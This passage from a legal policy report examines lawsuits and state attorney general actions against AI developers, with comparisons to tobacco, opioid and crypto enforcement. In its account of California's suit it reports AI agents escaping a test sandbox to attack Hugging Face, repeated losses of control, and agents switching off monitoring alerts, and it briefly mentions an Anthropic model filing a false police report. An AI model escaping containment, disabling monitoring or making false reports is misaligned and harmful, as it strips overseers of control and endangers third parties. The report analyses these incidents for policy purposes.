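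Litigation looks better when compared with Congress, which has not passed a law on companion chatbots, but a court judgment has been no quicker. OpenAI's parental controls appeared in 34 days because the company chose to introduce them, while the court spent the following year organising the cases.

### Secret settlements, public documents and affordable damages

A settlement can leave both the facts and the law unclear. Garcia's settlement ended her case before any appeals court could review Conway's ruling on speech and products. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal it earlier, as the free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Snap and TikTok similarly settled on undisclosed terms shortly before the first trial over social media addiction in January 2026, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*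 (2026). YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before another trial, as Patton (2026) reported in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*.

Class action settlements are more open, because a judge has to approve the terms and class members need to know them. That is why the details of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement are public.

Discovery can also bring out facts that a company would never have published. The authors' suit established how many pirated books Anthropic had downloaded. In Musk's case, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told lawyers under oath about a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Regulators and other claimants can use such evidence even if the original suit fails. But judges seal many documents, and a company that settles early may avoid producing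 the most damaging ones.

Another objection is that rich companies can treat damages as a cost of doing business. Anthropic's settlement equals about 2% of the $81 billion share offering it completed a year later. Still, the company paid $3,000 per book, far more than most printed copies cost, so buying the books would have been cheaper than pirating them. The possible $72 billion in damages probably influenced the company more than the amount it paid. In the death cases, a jury could add punitive damages, which no frontier developer can predict with confidence.

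Smaller companies have suffered much more from lawsuits than large ones. ROSS closed before any court had ruled against it, and Character.AI went bankrupt after settling. Litigation may therefore strengthen the largest developers, which can afford years of legal fees, even when their models carry the greatest risks.

### Rules made by accident

Judges rule on the arguments that the parties make, so important rules can depend on which arguments a lawyer chooses. Meta won its copyright case because the writers who sued argued it badly. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims by programmers who had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2022, alleging that the companies had taken their code from GitHub. The programmers had not made clear enough that they wanted to challenge the use of code as an AI input, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source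 Code Suit*.

*Garcia* could have affected many companies that were not involved in the case. Conway let the claim against Google proceed partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, the underlying model. Goldman fears that this theory could make any developer strictly liable for harm from an app that someone else built with its model. Developers might then refuse to let other companies build on their models. Conway had only the parties' arguments about one boy's death, whereas a legislature could hear from those other companies before adopting such a rule.

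The same flexibility lets claimants try ideas that no legislature has adopted. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on behalf of four advocacy groups. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, citing the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Unlike the suits over chatbots and books, this one directly concerns how developers build their most capable models.

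The groups must first show they are entitled to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to counter the practice, which gives the groups a plausible argument. The state attorney general can sue under the same law without meeting this requirement.

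## What can state attorneys general force AI companies to do?

Every American state has an attorney general, its chief lawyer, and voters in 43 states elect theirs. By mid-November 2026, at least eleven attorneys general had sued OpenAI, mostly under consumer protection laws much older than ChatGPT. These suits were all at an early stage, but two attorneys general had already used a different power, their supervision of charities, to change how OpenAI is run.

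### What a state can do that a private claimant cannot

Before suing, an attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to make a company hand over documents and answer questions. A private claimant normally has to file a case first, and often has to survive a motion to dismiss, to get the same information.

States can also ask for civil penalties, a sum for each violation that a company owes even if nobody can prove an injury. The maximum is $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law and $10,000 under the Florida law that the state has used against OpenAI. How a judge counts violations usually matters more than the maximum. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and if each loss of control were one violation, the penalty would be trivial:

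80 × $2,500 = $200,000

But judges can also count a separate violation for each misleading message that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, calculated this way, for Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants.

An attorney general can seek an injunction on behalf of the public without representing an injured client. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said her state's law lets her "step in on behalf of the whole group of Iowans" who have been hurt (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Terms of service that require users to take complaints to private arbitration generally do not stop her, because the state never agreed to them.

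### How charity law reached OpenAI

A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so the law gives the attorney general the job of suing. OpenAI began as a non-profit. It is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California (The Center Square, *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*), so both states had a say when it wanted to change its structure.

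In December 2024 OpenAI proposed moving its technology into a for-profit company, which would end the non-profit's oversight and remove the cap on investors' returns. It then raised $40 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, half of it on condition that the cap was gone by early 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). A long court challenge could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, which gave the two attorneys general great bargaining power without having to win a lawsuit.

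OpenAI gave up the plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025. On 28 October Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced that she did not object to the revised plan, and California's, Rob Bonta, announced a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main terms were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them.
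- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
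- OpenAI has to give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Bonta also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to have a body that can stop a release. OpenAI has such a body, but its independence is doubtful because all but one member of the Foundation's first board also sat on the company's board. The terms gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board.

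Neither attorney general is known to have gone to court to enforce the terms. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, so its oversight covered the testing that went wrong in July 2026. When Bonta sued over that testing, he named the Foundation as a defendant, but the front page of his complaint cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not charity law. Unsafe tests and public assurances leave records, but it would be hard to prove that a director put profit ahead of the mission.

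The charity power is also of little use against OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX did not grow out of charities, so an attorney general who wants to change how they test models has to use a different law.

### Florida's ten counts, and the states that followed

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that Altman had personally chosen which ChatGPT features to release. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot helped people plan mass shootings, encouraged suicide and addicted children.

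The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* breaks down the ten counts:

| Claim | Counts |
|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | 4 |
| Negligence | 2 |
| Product liability | 2 |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 |
| Public nuisance | 1 |

Uthmeier wants civil penalties, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). He also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). He alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13. If a judge counted each of them as one violation, 10,000 children would be enough for a $100 million penalty.

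Florida's complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court and more likely that a local jury will hear it. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for minors, including a tool that estimates a user's age and a more protective setting for anyone whose age is in doubt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

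Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts, but they share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Texas brought its own case against OpenAI and Altman soon afterwards (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

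Most of the eight states' demands concern children and vulnerable adults. The states also seek up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports a more ambitious demand, that OpenAI stop developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. Few proposals in Congress go as far. A judge would probably hesitate to grant this demand in a case about chatbot conversations, because an injunction normally has to match the harm the plaintiff has proved, and researchers have no agreed test for alignment that a court could apply.

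The states suing OpenAI had reason to expect at least a financial settlement. In August 2026 Meta settled similar claims about children's safety on social media, for $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That litigation began in 2023 with 42 attorneys general, compared with eight states in the OpenAI suit, and took almost three years.

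### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, and it disclosed the incident on 21 July.

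Thirteen days later, fifteen attorneys general led by Bird wrote to Altman. All were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until the company could show that it ran them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

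A letter like this is not an order, and OpenAI could ignore the last demand without breaking any law. The demand to preserve records matters more, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions if a lawsuit follows.

The demand to stop testing also has a drawback, because developers use these tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, and the federal review framework depends on the same kind of measurement. OpenAI's failure was in containing and monitoring its agents, so a halt only until it fixed those problems would be reasonable. A longer halt would leave both the company and the government knowing less about its models.

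### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced an investigation into the incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bonta sued in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. It argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.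 It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant watch.

OpenAI itself gave Bonta's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta says nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the problem.

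Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

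Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants are suing five developers, and they also list incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Incidents at other companies do not excuse OpenAI if its own tests were unsafe, but a judge may ask why only one company should be under a court order.

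The case had barely begun by early December, and no judge had considered the merits. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

California has two legal theories. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it has to show a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. As in the FTC's investigation, deception looks easier to prove, but a ruling on deception alone might only make OpenAI describe its tests more honestly.

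The nuisance claim could do more to change the tests themselves. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. California's 1872 definition covers anything that harms health or obstructs people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state has to prove that the interference is substantial, that its harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, and that OpenAI caused it. It does not have to show that OpenAI broke a specific safety rule. If the state wins, the judge can order OpenAI to abate (remove) the nuisance.

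Early nuisance cases mostly concerned the use of land, such as a factory fouling a river. States and cities later used the doctrine against products, with mixed results against tobacco and opioid companies. In California, a group of counties and cities won a nuisance case against three companies that had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes while knowing it was dangerous. The case began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million. If a case against OpenAI also took 19 years, the company would probably have replaced the models at issue many times before it ended.

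Bonta's claim is unusual because OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone, and the known victims were specific organisations. So far, the public has mainly been exposed to risk. The state says it has legitimate fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, emergency services, hospitals and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Judges can stop a nuisance before it does serious damage, but they usually want proof that the damage is likely.

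The state's best precedent may be the old cases in which courts sometimes treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before any explosion, even though the owner kept it on private land. More than 80 losses of control strengthen the comparison because they suggest a continuing condition rather than a single accident. OpenAI can answer that no incident has knocked out a power grid or a hospital, and that it has since improved its containment. If the judge accepts that the danger has passed, the court will have little left to order OpenAI to abate.

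Even if a state attorney general won, the court's order would be hard to draft. An order to test models "safely" would be as vague as the FTC's failed order against LabMD. A judge could instead require specific measures, such as live monitoring, a working shutdown procedure and prompt notice to anyone an agent has attacked.

### Letters about chatbots, and the cases of Grok and Character.AI

Attorneys general often write joint letters before they sue. On 25 August 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 44 others warned twelve AI companies about chatbots that had sexualised conversations with children (Werner, 2025, *California AG to AI Industry*). That December, another large group, led by Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia, wrote about chatbots that reinforce users' delusions and asked for outside audits.

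An attorney general's letter has more force when the attorney general also controls something the company wants. Bonta and Jennings wrote jointly to OpenAI about children's safety in September 2025, while they were reviewing its restructuring. In an interview later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman, and that some of the company's top people had met with his office (Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). OpenAI introduced parental controls six days later. The Raine family had sued the company a few weeks earlier, so the letter was at most one of the causes.

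The response to Grok was faster. In January 2026 Bonta opened an investigation into the sexualised images people were making with it, and two days later he ordered xAI to stop. X restricted the editing of photographs of real people that week, and 35 attorneys general wrote to demand more. Regulators in several other countries were acting at the same time, and two had blocked Grok, so the states were not solely responsible for the restrictions. Lawsuits over Grok's images have continued despite the restrictions.

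Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. By then Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for minors. The company's bankruptcy in October shows another advantage states have over private claimants. A state enforcing its consumer protection laws can usually continue its case and obtain an injunction despite the bankruptcy, though it would still have to seek any money alongside other creditors.

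### Publicity, fifty policies and hired lawyers

Attorneys general have a political interest in suing an unpopular technology company. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October were due to elect their attorney general less than three weeks later, and four of the eight attorneys general travelled to the Iowa Capitol to announce the suits together. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed after the election but promoted his case in his newsletter the following Sunday (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

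Publicity is only part of the explanation. Bird's office had been planning for a possible case since at least April, and judges will decide the claims on the evidence, whatever the officials' motives. Political ambition probably affects the choice of target more than the quality of the case. Voters have heard of ChatGPT and worry about their children, so a suit about teenagers is politically more attractive than one about how a company secures its model weights. Among the state suits against OpenAI, only California's is mainly about testing frontier models.

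OpenAI mainly objects that the states should work on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Companies also fear that fifty attorneys general will produce fifty sets of rules. This is a real danger for a developer with one underlying model, because the strictest order could in practice determine what users everywhere get. But so far the states have mostly copied one another, and a company can settle with many of them at once, as Meta did.

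Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for a national standard when Congress had more than 150 AI bills and most had not received a committee vote. Nebraska attorney general Mike Hilgers wanted parents from his state on the jury. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a federal bar on state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress* (2025)). President Trump's December 2025 order targets such laws, but not the general consumer protection statutes behind these suits.

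The shortage of expertise is harder to dismiss. In Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), Bird's deputy asked permission in April to hire a private law firm for the OpenAI investigation. He said the claims were novel and complex, no court had yet decided such claims, and the work would need extensive resources. Iowa would pay the firm a contingent fee, a share of any money recovered. This lets a small office take on a very large company at little risk to taxpayers. It also gives the lawyers more reason to seek a large payment than other remedies, such as a well-designed monitoring rule, that bring in no money.

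California used its own staff, and eight lawyers from Bonta's office appear on the complaint. But lawyers cannot judge on their own whether a test environment is secure, and the state has relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. If each honest incident report is used as evidence in a lawsuit, developers may write fewer of them. Subpoenas reduce the incentive to keep quiet, because the state can still force a company to hand over its records, but investigators have to know which records to ask for.

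## What happened when crypto, tobacco and opioids were regulated through enforcement?

Regulation by enforcement means setting the rules for an industry through lawsuits and settlements instead of announcing them beforehand. American officials have done this with cigarettes, opioid painkillers and crypto tokens. The cigarette cases produced lasting limits on marketing. The opioid cases produced tens of billions of dollars, most of it after hundreds of thousands of people had died. The crypto effort largely collapsed when a new president took office.

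### Why officials sue instead of writing rules

A US agency can usually make policy either by issuing a general rule or by bringing cases and letting the results guide other companies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court left that choice mainly to the agency, reasoning that nobody can foresee every problem a rule would need to cover. Attorneys general usually cannot write rules for a national industry, so they have less choice.

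*Regulation by Enforcement* (2024), a law review article, describes the advantages and drawbacks of this approach. Officials can stop harmful conduct while a rule is still years away, and a mistake in one case does less damage than a mistake in a rule that applies to everyone. But the public gets no chance to comment, a company may not learn that its conduct is illegal until the government sues, and officials may sue one company while leaving its competitor alone.

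John Reed Stark, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, rejected the criticism in testimony to Congress. He pointed out that the SEC had pursued companies for bribing foreign officials before Congress passed a statute on foreign bribery, and had dealt with many other new schemes the same way (Stark, 2024).

### Tobacco

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Smokers who sued had almost always lost, often because juries blamed them for smoking. The companies could not use that defence as easily against a state, which had not made the choice to smoke. *A Complex Achievement*, a journal article on the litigation, describes how this approach moved attention from the smokers' responsibility to the companies'.

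More than 40 states eventually sued the tobacco companies. In June 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion and accept federal regulation in exchange for limits on future lawsuits. Only Congress could grant those limits, and the Senate dropped the bill a year later. On 23 November 1998, 46 states signed a smaller deal, the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not need a vote in Congress. The other four states had already settled separately.

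The four largest manufacturers promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. According to Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database, they also had to give up billboards and cartoon advertising, dissolve three trade groups and publish internal documents.

More than 45 companies eventually joined the tobacco settlement, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. State legislatures passed laws requiring companies outside the settlement to pay into escrow, so that they could not easily undercut those that had joined. The best-known success of regulation by enforcement therefore depended partly on new statutes.

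The largest manufacturers raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack at once, about a fifth of what a pack then cost in a shop. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% price rise reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so this rise alone should have had roughly the following effect:

20% × 0.4 = 8%

Cigarette consumption fell by about 6% in 1999, roughly twice the previous year's decline. In federal surveys, the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. State tax increases and public health campaigns contributed to these declines along with the settlement.

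An opinion article in Psychiatric Times that advocates suing AI companies credits the tobacco litigation and the regulation that came with it for a fall in adult smoking from 43% to 12%. But the rate had already fallen to about 24% by 1998, the year of the settlement, so about 60% of the drop came before it. Tobacco companies also worked around the marketing limits. They more than doubled their spending on advertising and promotion between 1998 and 2003, mostly by paying for discounts.

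The settlement did not regulate what went into a cigarette. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to do that in 1996 under a 1938 statute, arguing that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority noted that the statute would have forced the FDA to ban cigarettes, because the agency considered them so unsafe, while Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on sale. The Court later relied on this decision in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

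Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate tobacco in June 2009, fifteen years after Mississippi sued the tobacco companies. The statute banned most flavoured cigarettes, let the FDA set standards for ingredients and made companies get permission before selling new products. Lawsuits had changed how companies marketed and priced cigarettes, but regulating the product itself required a statute.

### Opioids

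Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors it was less addictive than similar drugs. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading them and paid about $600 million, but it kept selling the drug. States, cities and counties later filed thousands of lawsuits against opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies.

In the first large national settlement, which took effect in 2022, Johnson & Johnson and the three biggest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion. The distributors also had to set up a shared system for spotting suspicious orders. About 645,000 Americans had died of opioid overdoses from 1999 through 2021, according to federal figures. The companies did not directly cause all of these deaths. ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* explains that prescription drugs drove the early ones, followed by heroin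 and then illegal fentanyl. Doctors had already cut their opioid prescribing by nearly half from its 2012 peak before the settlement money arrived, so the settlements have done more to pay for treatment than to prevent addiction.

The opioid settlements total more than $50 billion. Purdue's settlement took the longest. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, after its owners, the Sackler family, had taken out about $11 billion over roughly a decade. Its first bankruptcy plan protected the Sacklers from lawsuits, even by people who had not agreed to the plan, and the Supreme Court rejected that protection in 2024. A judge approved a new plan in November 2025. It took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, and provides about $7.4 billion in cash.

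The Sacklers are to pay about $6.5 billion of this over 15 years, and creditors who accept a smaller payment can now keep their right to sue them. Only about $850 million is for individuals and families, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has replaced Purdue. It may not market opioids or lobby, and a court-appointed monitor oversees it, according to HMP Global Learning Network. These terms are much stricter than those the tobacco companies accepted, but they came nineteen years after Purdue's first guilty plea.

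### The record of nuisance claims

Many of the opioid suits alleged a public nuisance, the theory California is now using against OpenAI. The theory helped produce settlements but did badly in the highest state courts. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million to deal with the state's opioid crisis. The state's supreme court reversed the order in November 2021, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product, partly because a manufacturer does not control the product after selling it.

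Ohio's supreme court reached a similar result on different grounds in December 2024, holding that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over products, even if the claimant only wanted a court order to fix the problem. The ruling threatened a $650 million judgment that two counties had won against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart (Smyth, Associated Press, 2024). The law firm Dechert noted that two state high courts had by then rejected nuisance claims over the opioid crisis.

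Trial judges in California have disagreed on nuisance claims over opioids. In 2021 one rejected claims against four manufacturers, but in 2022 another found Walgreens liable for contributing to a nuisance in San Francisco, and the company later settled for about $230 million. Legislators can also block such claims. After cities brought nuisance suits against gun makers, Congress passed a statute in 2005 that stopped most of them.

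The Oklahoma and Ohio decisions help OpenAI less against California's suit than against a state that uses nuisance law over ChatGPT, which is on sale to the public. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face and was running the test itself, so it cannot easily argue that the product had left its control.

Free speech is another obstacle to those claims. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports business in court, cites a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court barred officials from shutting down a newspaper as a nuisance. A judge might therefore hesitate to restrict what a chatbot can say. An order about how OpenAI contains its agents during tests would raise much less of a free speech problem, since breaking into a server is not ordinarily protected speech.

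### Crypto

The SEC's cases against crypto companies depended on whether a token is a security, such as a share or a bond. Anyone who sells securities to the public must normally register the sale, and a platform that trades them must register as an exchange. Congress included "investment contracts" in the definition of a security but did not say what they were. The Supreme Court did so in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about a Florida company that sold plots of orange grove and offered to tend them for the buyers. Under the *Howey* test, an investment contract exists if people:

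- invest money
- in a common enterprise
- expecting a profit
- from the efforts of others.

This definition fits fairly well when a start-up sells tokens to pay for building a network and tells buyers that the tokens will rise in value. It fits Bitcoin badly, because no company runs the network or promises to make it succeed. Many other tokens fall in between, and some become less dependent on their developers over time.

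In 2017 the SEC concluded that tokens sold by an organisation called The DAO were securities. It then applied the *Howey* test to other tokens, mostly through enforcement. It brought 30 crypto cases in 2022, 50% more than in 2021. The exchange Coinbase petitioned the SEC for rules in 2022, but the agency refused to write them.

The SEC's case against Ripple, the company behind the XRP token, shows how little a single case can settle. The SEC sued in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had sold securities when it sold XRP directly to institutions, which knew their money was going to the company. She ruled that its sales on public exchanges were not securities sales, because the buyers could not tell who was selling. She later fined Ripple $125 million, far less than the roughly $2 billion the SEC had asked for. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025,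 so the fine stands, but no appeals court decided whether her distinction was correct.

The SEC sued Coinbase on 6 June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange. A judge let most of the case proceed in March 2024. President Trump took office the following January, and the SEC dismissed the case on 27 February 2025, saying a new task force was working on a regulatory framework. The agency cannot file the case again. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said there would be no fines and no changes to the business, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

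The SEC dropped similar cases against other companies, and some of those companies undid changes they had made under pressure. In 2023 the exchange Kraken paid $30 million and stopped offering American customers staking, in which people lock up tokens for a reward. It brought the service back in most states in January 2025.

In March 2026 the SEC adopted nearly the opposite position. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which it issued jointly with the CFTC, the commodity markets regulator, lists 16 tokens that are not themselves securities, including XRP, Solana and Cardano. The SEC had called Solana and Cardano securities when it sued Coinbase. The *Howey* test still binds the courts, so a future SEC could change its interpretation again. In August the agency proposed its first set of rules designed for crypto offerings, after what Morrison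 Foerster's *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”* calls nearly a decade of informal guidance and enforcement.

Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and requires issuers to back them with reserves. The CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, passed the House that month but failed a procedural vote in the Senate by 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse* (2026). It had still not passed in mid-November, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026).

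Cases brought under ordinary fraud law held up better than the SEC's registration cases. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers of his exchange, FTX, and prosecutors did not need to show that any token was a security. The SEC was most vulnerable where it relied on a disputed reading of the statute that its next chairman did not share.

### How long it took, and what lasted

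| | Tobacco | Opioids | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official recognition of the problem | 1964, Surgeon General's report on smoking | 2007, Purdue's first guilty plea | 2017, SEC report on The DAO |
| First binding change across much of the industry | 1998 settlement, after 34 years | 2022 settlement, after 15 years | 2025 stablecoin statute, after 8 years |
| What changed | Marketing, prices and access to documents | Money for treatment, checks on orders, the end of Purdue | Reserves behind stablecoins |
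| Did it last? | Yes, and Congress added to it in 2009 | So far, though two state high courts have rejected the nuisance theory | The statute has, but the SEC dropped many of its cases |

The starting dates are debatable. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, for example, and counting from then would add 14 years to the tobacco delay. But even with later starting dates, all of these histories would still be slow compared with the development of AI models.

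The tobacco settlement probably lasted because 46 states signed it and received annual payments from it. No single official could cancel it, and states led by either party had a financial reason to defend it. The SEC's crypto policy, by contrast, depended on a majority of five commissioners. AI developers face enforcement by both groups of states and federal commissions, and their settlements with large groups of states are likely to outlast anything the Federal Trade Commission does alone.

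### What carries over to AI developers

Lawyers and journalists have compared the AI suits with tobacco and opioid litigation, but not with crypto enforcement. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, Mak (2026) compares Florida's claim that ChatGPT is a dangerous product with the tobacco cases. Hayden Miller, a lawyer at Brown Rudnick, warns in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* that the chatbot cases could grow as the opioid cases did. He lists five opioid defendants that went bankrupt, including Purdue and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

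The comparison works best for chatbots that harm their users. Lawyers can identify the victims, obtain the conversations and argue that the company knew of the danger. States are also cooperating and hiring private law firms, as they did against tobacco companies. They have moved faster this time. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker on secrecy. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking, and the settlement made them release much of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, uses tobacco to argue for transparency but says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Frontier developers already publish a good deal about the dangers of their models. But the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*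 (2026), argues that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. He calls relying only on liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

Cigarettes also changed little in the decades before the settlement, so an agreement about them stayed relevant. A court order written around one AI model could be out of date before an appeal ends. Tobacco companies could pass the cost of settling on to smokers, many of whom were addicted, while states protected the companies from cheaper competitors. An American AI developer that accepted expensive safeguards could lose customers to open-weight Chinese models, whose developers would be much harder for a state attorney general to sue.

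The greatest difference from frontier AI is that the harm from tobacco and opioids was already visible and could be counted in states' Medicaid bills and overdose deaths. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about harm that has not happened, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus or a lasting loss of human control. *The California Report* argues that governments can still act on such risks, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. Legislators can accept that reasoning, but a claimant in court usually has to show an injury. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions on AI, found that claims often failed on such preliminary questions before judges considered the harm.

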